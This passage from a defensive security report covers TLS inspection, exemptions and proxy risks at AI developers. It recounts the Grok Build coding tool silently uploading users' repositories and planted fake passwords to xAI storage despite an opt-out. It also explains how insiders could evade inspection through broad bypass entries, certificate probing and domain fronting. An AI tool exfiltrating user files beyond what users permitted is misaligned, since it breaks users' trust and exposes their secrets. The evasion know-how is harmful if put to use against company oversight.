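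The domain filter fails because the conversation and the storage uploads used the same host. Blocking that host would have stopped the code theft but also disabled the assistant. A decrypting proxy could have allowed /v1/responses and refused /v1/storage.

In a test with a repository of about 3 GB, cereblab saw uploads go directly to storage.googleapis.com but did not keep the log. Many companies need this domain for their own files. The name of xAI's storage area appeared in the URL path, which is visible only after decryption. A company using a proxy that decrypts traffic could therefore have blocked xAI's storage area without blocking its own.

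Decryption also showed that when Grok Build read a file of fake passwords during a task, it sent them unaltered to the model as part of the ordinary conversation. Blocking the storage path would not have stopped this, and the requests were of normal size.

#### xAI's response

On 13 July the uploads stopped without any update to the program. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran six more tests and found no storage requests, and that xAI's server had begun sending a setting that disabled them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the upload code remained in later versions, so xAI could turn uploads back on from its own servers. A company can't assume that a tool will keep behaving as it did when it was tested, which is a reason to inspect its traffic continuously.

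Switching off "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads in cereblab's tests, because the setting controls training, not what leaves the machine. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* says it was unclear how many people were affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, or how customers could verify the deletion. The company soon released the tool's source code, but Willison wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that he had seen no official explanation for the uploads. cereblab's evidence proves that xAI received and stored the data, but not that it trained a model on it.

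In this case, a vendor's product was working as its developers intended, apparently without most users knowing, and nobody was stealing from an employer. On the network, though, it looked much like insider theft, because a program on a work machine sent a source repository over an encrypted connection to a service the company might well have approved.

### Recognising a secret

cereblab knew exactly what to look for, because the marked files were part of the experiment. A company's inspection software receives millions of ordinary requests and has to decide which of them contain secrets.

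Inspection software first has to turn the data back into files. Git compresses the contents of a bundle, so searching the raw upload for a line of source code would find nothing. In the 12 GB test, each 75 MB chunk was a slice of a larger upload, and cereblab couldn't unpack one to look for a particular file. Software that examines each request separately would have the same difficulty. It would have to collect the chunks, put them in order and unpack the result, and even that fails if the insider has encrypted the files beforehand.

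Once it has readable files, the software can compare them with the company's secrets in several ways.

| Method | What it looks for | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A confidentiality marking | Copying the text into a new document |
| Exact fingerprint | The hash of a whole known file | Changing a single byte |
| Partial fingerprints | Hashes of many short passages | Rewriting the text |
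| Planted marker | A unique string hidden in a repository | Leaving out the files that contain it |
| Classifier | Text that resembles the company's code or documents | Material unlike its training examples |

Partial fingerprints suit source code best, because they still match if someone renames a file, copies half of it or pastes it into an email. The company has to remove passages that also appear in public code, or engineers who use popular open-source libraries will set off false alarms. Planted markers cost almost nothing and rarely cause false alarms. Neither method is much use for the first draft of a new idea, because the company may not have registered it as a secret yet.

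False alarms limit how sensitive any of these methods can be. If staff make a million uploads a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers receive 1,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, checking them takes 83 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. The company can reduce the load by also checking which account receives the upload. Source code sent to a personal account deserves a call to the employee, but sending it to the company's own code host is normal.

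Some secrets have no fixed form that a filter can match. An engineer might message a friend a two-sentence description of an unpublished training method, in new words. The proxy would decrypt the message, but even a human reviewer who didn't know the project might see nothing wrong with it.

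## What cannot be decrypted: certificate pinning and research tools

TLS inspection works only when a program accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the site's own. Browsers on managed laptops usually accept it, but other software often rejects it and fails to connect. The company then has to fix the program, block it or exempt its traffic from inspection. An insider can exploit an exemption that is too broad.

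### Certificate pinning

A program that uses certificate pinning rejects any certificate or key except the ones it was built to expect. The IETF defines a pin as a relationship between a host name and one or more public keys in the site's certificate chain. Without pins, any certificate authority in the trust store can vouch for any site.

The engineer might upload the source code archive with a files.example desktop app that contains a fingerprint of the site's public key.

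1. The app connects, and the proxy presents its substitute certificate for files.example.
2. The app verifies the chain. This check succeeds if the app uses the laptop's trust store.
3. The app computes the fingerprint of each key in the chain and compares it with the one it contains. None of them match, because the keys belong to the proxy and the company.
4. The app closes the connection before sending any of the file.

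The proxy can't solve this by presenting the site's real certificate, because it would then need the site's private key to sign the handshake.

Chrome also has built-in pins, which map sites to the authorities that should vouch for them and protect features such as sign-in (Google, 2023). But Chrome skips the pin check when the certificate chain ends in a root that a user or administrator installed, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*. The reasoning is that anyone who can install a root on a computer already controls it and could alter Chrome itself. Firefox makes the same exception by default. A company can therefore inspect browser traffic even to pinned sites.

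Native programs don't make this exception unless their developers write one. Proxymate, an open-source intercepting proxy, lists the Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram desktop apps among those that fail even on a machine that trusts its root certificate. For some pinned apps, the company can have staff use the web version instead, because the browser accepts the proxy's certificate. This doesn't help with Signal or WhatsApp, which encrypt messages end to end inside the TLS connection, so the proxy still couldn't read them after decrypting the TLS layer. An AI developer should normally block such apps on laptops that can access source code.

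Pinning is a developer's choice, and many tools do without it. Grok Build, for example, accepted the certificates from cereblab's proxy.

### Client certificates and SSH

In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, which lets a service admit only machines that hold an approved key. Inspection breaks this arrangement even if the client trusts the company root:

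1. The proxy opens its own connection to the service, and the service asks for a client certificate.
2. The client's certificate is not secret, so the proxy could forward a copy. The service also requires a signature from the matching private key, which never leaves the client.
3. The proxy can't reuse a signature from its connection with the client. As de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot explain for the server's side, the signature covers a hash of the handshake messages. The two connections have different messages, so the client's signature is valid for only one of them.
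4. The service refuses the connection.

A company could give the proxy the client's private key, but anyone who took over the proxy could then impersonate that client. It is usually safer to exempt the one service that needs mutual TLS from inspection. Cato Networks, which sells TLS inspection, tells customers who combine mutual TLS with a proxy login to contact support if the usual certificate settings don't work.

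A TLS proxy can't read an SSH handshake because SSH is a different protocol. SSH also doesn't normally use certificates from the authorities in a trust store. The client remembers each server's public key and warns the user or refuses to connect if the key changes. A specialised interceptor could present a key that the company had installed in advance, but it can't pass on a login made with a private key, because the user's signature is tied to the session with the interceptor. The simplest solution is still to block outbound SSH and use Git over HTTPS.

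### Research tools and their trust stores

Most research tools that fail under inspection do so because they use their own list of trusted roots, not because they pin certificates. They don't check the operating system's list, where administrators installed the company's certificate. Ansys' *SSL Failures with Language‑Specific Package Managers* describes a typical case in which the system's package installer works but pip for Python and npm for JavaScript fail.

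An error message often doesn't show whether a program failed because it lacks the company's root certificate or because it pins a key. The quickest test is to add the root certificate through the program's documented setting and try again. If the program still fails, the cause may be a pinned key or a client certificate.

| Tool | Roots it trusts by default | Supported fix |
|---|---|---|
| requests, a Python web library | Certifi's copy of Mozilla's list | Point REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE at a file that includes the company root |
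| pip 24.2 or later | Operating system's store and Certifi's list | Install the root in the operating system |
| uv, a newer Python installer | Its own copy of Mozilla's list | Turn on system-certs |
| conda | Certifi's list | Set ssl_verify to truststore or to a certificate file |
| Git over HTTPS | Depends on how someone built it | Set http.sslCAInfo; on Windows, choose schannel |
| Docker | Host's store for pulling images; each image's own store inside containers | Install the root on the host and in every image |
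| huggingface_hub 1.0 or later | Certifi's list | Set SSL_CERT_FILE or supply a custom client |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud command-line tools | Usually a bundled list | Set AWS_CA_BUNDLE, core/custom_ca_certs_file and REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE respectively |
| Claude Code | Operating system's store and Mozilla's list | Install the root in the operating system, or set NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS |

#### Python and conda

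Certifi packages Mozilla's list of root certificates for Python programs and does not support changes to it. An engineer can add the company root to the file by hand, but the next update will overwrite it. Programs built on the requests library need a setting that points to a different certificate file.

pip's *HTTPS Certificates* explains that pip began using system certificates by default in version 24.2, so an older pip in a forgotten environment may fail where a new one works. Astral's *TLS certificates* says that uv still uses its own list unless someone tells it otherwise. In a discussion of this behaviour, *Use the system trust store for HTTPS requests*, one user behind an inspecting firewall reported that requests and pip both worked while uv failed on the same machine.

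According to conda's *Settings*, conda can use the operating system's certificate store from version 23.9. However, conda environments on Linux may install a separate store that takes precedence over the system's, according to pip-system-certs. The same tool can therefore work in one of a researcher's environments and fail in another.

A certificate setting may add to a tool's default list of trusted roots or replace it. In uv, SSL_CERT_FILE replaces the list, so the file needs the public roots as well as the company root. With only the company root, uv will accept inspected sites but reject exempted ones, because exempted sites present their real certificates.

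#### Git and containers

Git uses the curl library for HTTPS, and curl's default list of trusted roots depends on how it was built. On Windows, Git can use schannel, the built-in TLS software, which reads the certificates that administrators manage centrally. Git's documentation also warns that proxies must not modify or buffer its traffic. A proxy that holds each upload until it has finished scanning may therefore break a large push even if Git trusts its certificate.

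A container is an isolated package of a program and the files it needs, including its own trust store. Ansys' *Using Docker with TLS-Inspecting Proxy Servers* identifies three places that need the company's root certificate: the host machine, the Docker service that fetches images, and the containers that download software during a build. Docker advises adding the certificate when building an image. A certificate added to a running container is lost when Docker recreates the container, which may happen on a training cluster whenever a job restarts.

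A company can put its root certificate into one base image and require teams to build on that image. Any image that trusts the company root should stay inside the company, because a customer who ran it would trust certificates from the company's proxy and from anyone who stole the proxy's key.

#### Model downloads

Researchers download public models and datasets from Hugging Face with the huggingface_hub library. Version 1.0 replaced the web library requests with httpx and moved file transfers to a separate component, hf_xet, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*. Scripts that set REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE for the older library may therefore stop working after an upgrade. A company can now supply its own connection settings through the set_client_factory function. Tests should include a large file, because a request for a model's description may succeed through httpx even when the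 file transfer through hf_xet fails.

#### AI coding agents

By default, Claude Code trusts both Mozilla's list and the operating system's store, so it normally works under inspection once administrators have installed the company root. Anthropic notes that copies running on older versions of Node.js can't read the system store and need a separate setting. Background agents inherit the environment of whichever terminal first started their shared supervisor process, so they can miss settings made in a terminal and fail intermittently. Anthropic recommends putting certificate settings in Claude Code's settings file.

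OpenAI's Codex CLI used to handle certificates separately for login, model requests and streaming. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies*, reports that version 0.129.0 unified the handling. Until then, a developer might have logged in but found that the agent couldn't connect.

Some tools have features that do not work behind TLS inspection under any settings. Claude Science, a research assistant that runs on staff computers, needs one certificate file for its own connections and a differently built one for package downloads. Anthropic's *Use Claude Science on a corporate network* lists the assistant's local connectors, which are bundled research tools, as unsupported behind TLS inspection. A company that wants those connectors has to exempt their traffic from inspection.

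### Turning certificate checks off

A researcher whose download fails can usually fix it in a minute by turning off certificate checks. In Python the setting is verify=False, and Git and Node.js have environment variables that do the same. The tool then accepts any certificate, including the proxy's.

Turning off certificate checks leaves the machine less secure than it was before inspection. If someone on the network poses as a package site, pip no longer rejects the false certificate and installs whatever the impostor sends. That code runs with the researcher's access to source code, so it can steal files. A Git push to an impostor gives away both the source code and the login token.

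conda's *Disabling SSL verification* warns that the option lets a computer download and run arbitrary code over a connection it can't verify. It also advises users to clear the variable straight after use, because other tools may recognise it and stop checking certificates too. Yet conda's *Using non-standard certificates* suggests turning verification off as a possible answer to certificate errors, and a hurried researcher may find that advice first.

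Git's GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY variable turns off certificate checks whenever it is set, whatever its value (Hamano, 2022, *environ*). Someone who sets it to "false" to restore the checks leaves them off.

The security team may not notice any of this, because the proxy keeps decrypting traffic. Administrators can search scripts, images and settings files for options that turn off certificate checks, and CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, has a rule that flags verify=False. They can also set up an internal test site with an untrusted certificate and have each machine's tools try to connect to it, since any tool that succeeds has its checks turned off.

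### Very large transfers

Even when every certificate works, the proxy may not keep up with AI training traffic. If 100 machines each download a 500-gigabyte model, the proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt 50 terabytes, which takes at least 11 hours over a 10-gigabit link. Hugging Face's downloader requests 16 ranges of a file at once by default, so 100 machines fetching one file each could have 1,600 requests open.

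Downloads add most of this load but little of the theft risk, so the proxy can skip scanning incoming data. It still has to decrypt the connection to scan outgoing data.

Checkpoints are harder because they are uploads. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training so that a failed run can resume. It also holds the training software's running calculations, which can make it several times larger than the weights. A job that saved a 10-terabyte checkpoint to cloud storage every hour would send an average of 22 gigabits per second through the proxy.

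A legitimate checkpoint and a stolen one contain the same kind of data, so scanning the contents would not help much. The account receiving the data is more useful evidence. A proxy can read the account from the start of the request and forward the rest without scanning it, which saves a lot of work, although the proxy must still decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. Under pressure to keep expensive machines busy, many administrators would rather exempt the storage service from inspection altogether.

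### The bypass list

The bypass list contains the destinations or programs whose traffic the proxy passes through without decrypting. Some entries, such as banks and health services, protect employees' privacy. Others cover pinned programs, mutual TLS and transfers too large for the proxy. Administrators probably add many entries to get a failed tool working again.

Software vendors encourage broad exemptions from inspection. Unity, which makes software for building games and simulations, tells administrators that it is simplest to put entire domains on the proxy's exception list, including googleapis.com and microsoft.com. It also publishes a longer list of exact host names, which takes more work to maintain. An exemption for all of googleapis.com would cover storage.googleapis.com, where cereblab saw Grok Build send some of its uploads.

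Lists of destinations that a firewall must allow can have the same effect if an administrator copies them into the bypass list. Cloudera's *AMPs in airgapped environment with Proxy* includes Amazon's and Google's shared storage domains and all of GitHub. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* includes every address under cloudfront.net, the domain of an Amazon delivery network that any customer can use to serve a site.

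Entries also remain after they are no longer needed. According to *Download via Xet*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the company added one download host in February 2025 and two more that April, then dropped the February host and several older names from its official list in July 2026. An administrator who follows such changes will add each new name promptly, because downloads fail without it, but may not remove the old names, because keeping them doesn't cause any failures.

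For each entry, the proxy can log the connection but can't read the request, so nobody inspects what leaves. In *Confirming GET-only Requests to huggingface.co for Firewall Whitelisting*, a company whose firewall can't filter by HTTP method asked Hugging Face to confirm that downloads never submit data. Confirmation would cover only Hugging Face's own software, so an engineer could still write a different program that uploads files to the same domain.

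Keeping the exemption list secret offers little protection. Anyone with a managed laptop can open a site and look at its certificate in the browser. If the certificate comes from a public authority instead of the company, the site is exempt from inspection. An insider can check dozens of storage services this way in an hour without sending any data.

### A storage domain exempted for training jobs

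Suppose an AI developer stores training data and checkpoints with a provider at cloudstore.example. The developer's files are in a storage area, or bucket, called lab-data. One of its engineers has a personal bucket with the same provider, called engineer77.

On Monday the developer turns on inspection for the research cluster. The training jobs run in containers without the company's root certificate, so they reject the proxy's certificate and can't read their data, leaving hundreds of machines idle. The administrator on call adds cloudstore.example and all its subdomains to the bypass list, and the jobs restart within minutes. The ticket is marked "temporary", but nobody sets an end date.

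Six months later the engineer copies a 3-gigabyte source repository from the cluster to engineer77. The proxy finds the destination on the bypass list and lets the upload through. Its log shows a training machine sending data to cloudstore.example, which the cluster's machines do all day. If they normally send 40 terabytes of checkpoints a day, the repository adds less than 0.01%. A 500-gigabyte set of weights would add 1.25%, well within normal day-to-day variation.

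The developer could have restarted the jobs with a much narrower exemption.

| Exemption | Where the engineer can still send unread data |
|---|---|
| All of cloudstore.example, for every machine | Any bucket, from any machine |
| All of cloudstore.example, for training machines only | Any bucket, from a training machine |
| lab-data.cloudstore.example, for training machines only | Another bucket, if the provider ignores a false server name |
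| None, with the company root in the container image | Nowhere at this provider |

The third row depends on how the provider writes its addresses. Some providers accept the bucket's name either in the path, as in cloudstore.example/lab-data, or in the host name, as in lab-data.cloudstore.example. The proxy can't read the path without decrypting, so it can exempt a single bucket only if the bucket's name is in the host name. Claude Science has a similar rule for its network allowlist. It rejects storage addresses with the bucket in the path, and administrators can't override this, but they can permit a host named after one bucket.

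Even then, the engineer could use domain fronting to reach engineer77 behind the exempted name, unless the provider refuses requests whose TLS server name and HTTP Host header don't match. A private link to the company's own storage avoids the problem.

### Choosing an alternative to exemption

An internal mirror is the best option for public material, because the cluster then makes no outside connection that needs decrypting. Only the mirror, rather than hundreds of container images, has to trust the company's root certificate. The mirror also downloads each file once, so if 100 machines fetched a 500-gigabyte model, 500 gigabytes would pass through the proxy instead of 50 terabytes. Conda lets administrators direct every user to an on-premises repository, and Claude Science removes the public package sites from its allowlist when someone configures a mirror.

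If a tool has to contact an outside service, the next choice is to correct its trust store. The company can distribute the root certificate and matching settings through device management and base images before it turns on inspection, then test each tool on a small group of machines. Cato's instructions for Claude Code take this approach, and the repair is successful only if the tool works with inspection still on. The preparation takes days but would have prevented the Monday outage.

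Some programs will still fail when the proxy tries to decrypt their traffic, because they pin a key or use mutual TLS. If the company needs such a program, it should exempt the program from decryption only on named machines and only for the exact hosts the program contacts. A network proxy usually knows which machine opened a connection but not which program, so software on the device has to supply that information. The exemption is safest on machines that run automated jobs and don't let staff log in, since an engineer with a login could run another program under the same exemption. Each exemption also needs an owner and an end date.

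Volume limits can contain some of the remaining risk. If a pinned update program normally sends 20 megabytes a day, the company can block it at 100 megabytes and investigate. That would stop most source repositories, but a few important files could still get through. The same method does little for the storage exemption, because a limit loose enough for 40 terabytes of checkpoints would also let through a complete set of weights. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a different safeguard, which lets Enterprise Plus customers register their outbound addresses and require everyone connecting from them to log in. This prevents anonymous use but does not by itself rule out personal accounts.

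## Security risks that inspection creates and how to limit them

Exemptions leave some traffic unread, but decrypting the rest creates security risks. The proxy checks certificates for every machine behind it, so a fault in those checks affects them all. Anyone who obtains its signing key can impersonate almost any site to those machines. The proxy also handles passwords, login tokens and source code in readable form, which an administrator or intruder could steal.

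### One certificate check for the whole company

Behind an inspection proxy, a browser can't catch a forged certificate that the proxy has accepted. Suppose the proxy fails to check certificates, and an attacker controls a router between the company and packages.example:

1. A researcher's laptop requests a software package, and the proxy opens its own connection to packages.example.
2. The attacker's router answers in the site's place with a homemade certificate.
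3. The proxy accepts the certificate and issues a substitute signed with the company's key.
4. The laptop finds nothing wrong with the substitute and installs whatever the attacker sends.

A proxy that doesn't check certificates exposes every inspected connection in the company without anyone seeing a warning, whereas a researcher who turns off those checks in one tool exposes only that tool. According to CISA, the browser may also be unable to determine which protocols and ciphers the proxy has negotiated with the site.

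#### What researchers measured in 2016

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) looked for inspection in 7.75 billion TLS handshakes with Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare. Each browser lists its ciphers and extensions in a characteristic way. If a request was labeled as coming from Chrome but the handshake offered a feature Chrome had never supported, some other program had probably opened the connection. The study found interception in 4.0% of the Firefox connections, 6.2% of the shopping connections and 10.9% of Cloudflare's US connections. Much of it came from antivirus software on people's own computers.

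The best-known results concern corporate proxies and other network devices (middleboxes). Inspection made 62% of middlebox connections less secure than the browser's own connection would have been, and improved fewer than 1%. It left 58% with severe vulnerabilities, meaning that an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt the traffic, for example because the proxy offered ciphers that researchers had already broken. These percentages come from the shopping connections whose headers revealed a proxy, a much smaller sample than the 7.75 billion handshakes.

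The team also tested 12 corporate products in early 2016. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five of those introduced severe vulnerabilities. The exception was a Blue Coat product that copied the browser's list of ciphers. It still skipped some checks that browsers make, such as consulting the browser makers' lists of revoked certificates.

Some of the researchers worked at Mozilla, Google and Cloudflare, which have reasons to dislike inspection. But a separate university team reached similar conclusions.

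#### What a second team found in 2018

Waked and colleagues tested 13 appliances between July 2017 and March 2018. They placed each appliance between a client and a web server they controlled, then had the server present faulty certificates that Firefox was known to reject. They kept the default inspection settings, assuming that vendors should make these safe.

| Weakness | Appliances affected, out of 13 | What an attacker could do |
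|---|---|---|
| No certificate validation by default | 4 | Pose as any site with a homemade certificate |
| Accepts certificates signed with MD5, a broken hash function | 11 | Forge a certificate authority that the proxy trusts |
| Doesn't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate | 10 | Keep using a stolen certificate and key |
| Accepts a site's 512-bit RSA key and presents a 2,048-bit one to the browser | 5 | Break the site's weak key without the browser noticing |

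One of the four appliances, from Comodo, had a setting to accept all certificates and kept accepting them after the researchers turned the setting off. Another, from UserGate, had inspection on by default, so its users were exposed before an administrator changed any settings.

#### What has changed since

Both teams reported their findings to the vendors. A10 added a setup wizard that recommends better ciphers, and Fortinet fixed a known weakness in key exchange in September 2016. Some companies did not reply, and several others told Durumeric and colleagues that secure settings were the customer's responsibility.

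Updates sometimes fixed one flaw and introduced another. By 2018 Cisco's appliance had dropped the weak ciphers that Durumeric's team had found, but its latest version accepted expired intermediate certificates that an earlier version had blocked. WebTitan fixed its vulnerability to one known attack but began accepting SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of newer appliances. The cipher results are probably out of date, because TLS 1.3 removed many weak options and encryption libraries have dropped others. The certificate validation results may be less outdated, because a newer protocol does not force a product to check certificates properly. Buyers should treat both studies as reasons to test a product, not as descriptions of current products.

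### A key that can impersonate any site

An insider who copied the proxy's signing key could use it against colleagues:

1. The engineer sets up a server and redirects a colleague's traffic to it, perhaps with false DNS answers on hotel Wi-Fi.
2. The colleague opens the company's code host. The engineer's server presents a certificate for it, signed with the stolen key.
3. The browser trusts the company root and accepts the certificate.
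4. The server passes traffic to the real code host and copies the colleague's login token on the way.
5. The engineer uses the token to download source code, and the code host's log names the colleague.

A hardware security key at login may not prevent this, because it checks the site's name, and the browser accepts that name as correct. An always-on VPN that fails closed makes step 1 much harder by keeping the laptop's traffic off the hotel network. Because of forward secrecy, the stolen key can't decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 traffic, so the thief has to get between a laptop and a site while the connection is live.

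Waked and colleagues found that seven appliances stored the signing key in a file that any account on the appliance could read. One of these, from Trend Micro, encrypted the file, but the researchers guessed the passphrase, "trend", using a list of common English words.

Trend Micro, McAfee and CacheGuard each shipped the same key with every installation of its product. An attacker could install a trial copy, extract the key and impersonate sites to any of that vendor's customers who had kept the default key. McAfee put a note inside the certificate advising customers to generate their own, but gave no warning during installation. CacheGuard's manual wrongly stated that the product generated a new key for each installation.

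Recovering from a stolen key is slow because the company has to remove the old root from every laptop and container image and install a new one. Inspected connections fail on any machine that does not yet have the new root. A company can prepare by installing a spare root in advance and keeping its private key offline.

### Passwords, tokens and code in one place

If 1,000 employees each use 20 online services, the proxy may handle 20,000 login tokens a day, along with any passwords employees type. A stolen token can open an account without a password until it expires. The proxy also receives all the source code that staff send to an outside code host or AI assistant.

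Proxy administrators are insiders who can access decrypted traffic. One of them could turn on a diagnostic recording of traffic to the code host and collect source code as colleagues send it. The code host's records would contain nothing unusual because the administrator would not have logged in to it. Before the company installed the proxy, the same person might have had no access to source code.

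When an AI developer rents inspection from a cloud provider, the provider's systems decrypt the traffic, so the provider's staff, or anyone who breaks into those systems, may be able to read it. The developer should find out where decryption happens, who holds the signing key, and whether the provider can record content without the developer's knowledge.

### Attacks on gateways and firewalls in 2025 and 2026

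Governments have repeatedly warned of attacks on the devices that companies use to filter traffic. In September 2025, CISA (2025) ordered US federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of compromise after attackers targeted flaws in the firewalls' VPN web server. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the order covered hundreds of devices, and that an intruder could take full control of a firewall, disable its protections and collect sensitive data.

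The following month, CISA issued an emergency directive about F5, which makes network devices that manage and secure web traffic. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes the directive as saying that attackers linked to a foreign state had taken part of the source code for F5's BIG-IP products and information about vulnerabilities. Stolen source code can help attackers find flaws in every customer's device.

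In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in the login portal of Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS software* explains that an attacker without an account could run code as root, the most powerful user on the device. CyberScoop noted that the attacks began before Palo Alto's warning and the company did not say when they started.

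#### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, attackers began exploiting PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, which many firewalls use for their web pages. Arghire reported in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026) that two of the compromised firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) draws on Check Point's research to describe another set of attacks, which targeted the company's gateways. The attackers broke in through a portal for remote staff, used a second flaw to gain root access, and installed a backdoor made for Check Point devices. From there they reached a server that ran virtual machines and wiped it. The first wave began on 30 October, about a week after a fix became available.

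Installing updates quickly would have protected those customers, but a fix is not always available. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) summarises the security company Eclypsium's study of notices that network equipment makers published between 15 October and 19 November. Of 38 notices announcing fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, 33 concerned third-party components, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH. When the PHP project releases a fix, customers must wait for each vendor to build it into the device's software. On 20 November, several vendors, including Fortinet and Juniper, had only partial PHP2Shell fixes or none for some of their products.

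#### What these attacks mean for inspection

The reports don't show that any of these attackers read decrypted traffic or stole a signing key. Several of the flaws were in login and remote-access portals, not in the inspection software. But many firewalls run both, so an attacker with root access could probably turn on the inspection software's recording features or use its signing key.

A company can reduce this risk by running the remote-access gateway and the outbound forward proxy on separate machines. The gateway must accept connections from the internet, but the proxy doesn't need to. Laptops outside the office can connect to the gateway first and reach the proxy through it. An attacker who takes over the gateway still has to break into the proxy, which should accept administrator logins only from a few internal machines.

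Patching a compromised proxy may not remove a backdoor. If someone exploited the proxy before the company patched it, the company should rebuild it, replace the signing key and cancel the login tokens that passed through it.

### Limiting the damage

The NSA published advice on these risks in November 2019, in *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to apply it. The NSA's main recommendations are to inspect traffic only once, restrict and protect the signing authority, and limit what administrators can do.

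#### Inspect once

Some companies decrypt the same traffic more than once, for example in antivirus software on the laptop and again at the office proxy. Each additional inspection point adds a signing key, a readable copy of the data and a chance of faulty certificate checks. The laptop's software receives only the office proxy's certificate, so it can't correct the proxy's faulty checks.

Antivirus software may also be less secure than a proxy at intercepting TLS. Durumeric and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 client-side products they tested reduced security. A company that runs a proxy should turn off TLS interception in its antivirus software, which can still scan files on the laptop. If several security tools need decrypted traffic, one proxy can decrypt it and pass it to them over a protected internal link.

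#### Restrict the signing authority

A company's certificate authority can issue certificates for many purposes, such as signing software or logging staff in to a VPN. The proxy only needs to issue certificates for websites, so the company can keep its root key offline and give the proxy a narrowly limited intermediate certificate.

| Limit on the proxy's certificate | What it prevents | Practical problem |
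|---|---|---|
| Server authentication only | Signing malware as company software, or logging in as an employee | The company has to add the limit when it issues the certificate |
| Name constraints that exclude the company's own domains | Impersonating internal services | Some software doesn't enforce them |
| Path length of zero | Creating more certificate authorities | The NSA's advice omits it |

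Cooper (2019) suggested the path length limit in *Managing Risk from TLS Inspection*, a reply to the NSA. Cooper, who runs PKI Solutions, a firm that helps companies manage certificates, agreed with much of the NSA's advice but warned that some of it is hard to carry out. Inspection appliances produce a generic request for an authority certificate, so administrators have to do extra work to restrict the certificate to server authentication.

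Cooper also objected to the NSA's recommendation that an external authority issue the signing certificate. Commercial authorities generally don't sell certificates that let a customer issue certificates for any site. The NSA may have meant an authority outside the proxy, not outside the company. Either way, a company can create a private root used only for inspection. If someone steals the proxy's key, the company can withdraw that root without affecting the certificates for its VPN and internal services.

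Software can ignore name constraints without warning. All 13 appliances that Waked and colleagues tested accepted a certificate that violated its issuer's constraints, although Firefox rejected it. Some programs also ignore constraints in a root certificate, so the company should put them in the proxy's intermediate certificate. A tester can then issue a certificate that violates the constraints and check that browsers, pip and Git each reject it.

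#### Protect the signing key

Cooper notes that many inspection appliances don't support hardware security modules and keep the signing key in software, where it is less protected than the signing keys a company keeps in hardware. An AI developer should buy only appliances that support these modules.

A hardware module stops a thief from copying the key, but someone who controls the proxy can still use the module to sign certificates. The company can limit how many certificates the module signs per hour and send the module's log to another system. A proxy normally reuses a certificate for each site, so a burst of new certificates, or one for a site that nobody has visited, deserves investigation.

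#### Limit administrators

The people who configure the proxy should not be able to read what it decrypts. Investigators who need to read an upload should get a second person's approval and have access only to that case. The proxy should delete passwords and tokens before it writes a log, and any full recording should alert a different team.

NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management* recommends the same principle of least privilege for session keys, which a company may store to decrypt traffic later. It also calls for encrypting all keys in storage and in transit, except while a process is using them.

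Researchers have proposed stronger technical limits. *Madtls* (2023) describes systems that decrypt traffic inside protected hardware, where even the machine's administrator should not be able to read it. Other designs extend TLS so that the two ends decide what a device between them can read. Those extensions suit connections where a company controls both ends, but they could help with the engineer's upload only if files.example adopted them.

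#### Test the proxy before trusting it

Durumeric and colleagues advise administrators to test their proxies with public sites such as badssl.com, which presents expired, self-signed and otherwise faulty certificates. A tester opens each page from a managed laptop and checks that the proxy blocks it. The tester can also check for a shared signing key by installing two copies of the product and comparing their root certificates, as Waked and colleagues did.

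Testers should run the tests after every update, given how Cisco's and WebTitan's products changed. Once automated, the tests take perhaps an hour. Testers should also check for a button that lets staff continue past a certificate error. Waked and colleagues found one on the error pages of Sophos and Trend Micro.

### When the proxy lags behind the browser

Inspection can also hold back improvements in encryption. A future quantum computer could break the Diffie-Hellman exchange that protects most connections, so an attacker might record traffic now and decrypt it years later. To prevent this, browsers combine Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM, a method that should resist quantum computers. Chrome has offered this combination by default on desktops since 2024.

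The browser's support for ML-KEM covers only its connection to the proxy. If the proxy doesn't offer ML-KEM on its own connection to files.example, the engineer's upload crosses the internet with only the older key exchange. The browser can show a quantum-resistant connection even though the longer and more exposed part of the route isn't quantum-resistant.

The change can also break old equipment. An ML-KEM key share is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the usual elliptic-curve method, so the first message of the handshake may no longer fit in one packet. Some inspection devices dropped the connection when that message was split across two packets.

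A tester can find the problem by recording the proxy's outbound ClientHello and comparing its key exchange methods with those of a current browser. The urgency depends on how long the data will stay sensitive. This year's source code may be worth little by the time anyone can decrypt it, while personal records and some long-term research plans may still matter. A company that can't upgrade soon could exempt from inspection the few sites that handle the data that will stay sensitive longest, provided staff can't upload files to personal accounts there.

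### What employees are entitled to

Staff use work laptops to check bank accounts, book medical appointments and write to lawyers. Inspection can expose this private traffic, so companies usually put banking and health sites on the bypass list. This weakens security only slightly, because few such sites let a person store a source repository, but the company should check that a vendor's "health" category does not include file-sharing services.

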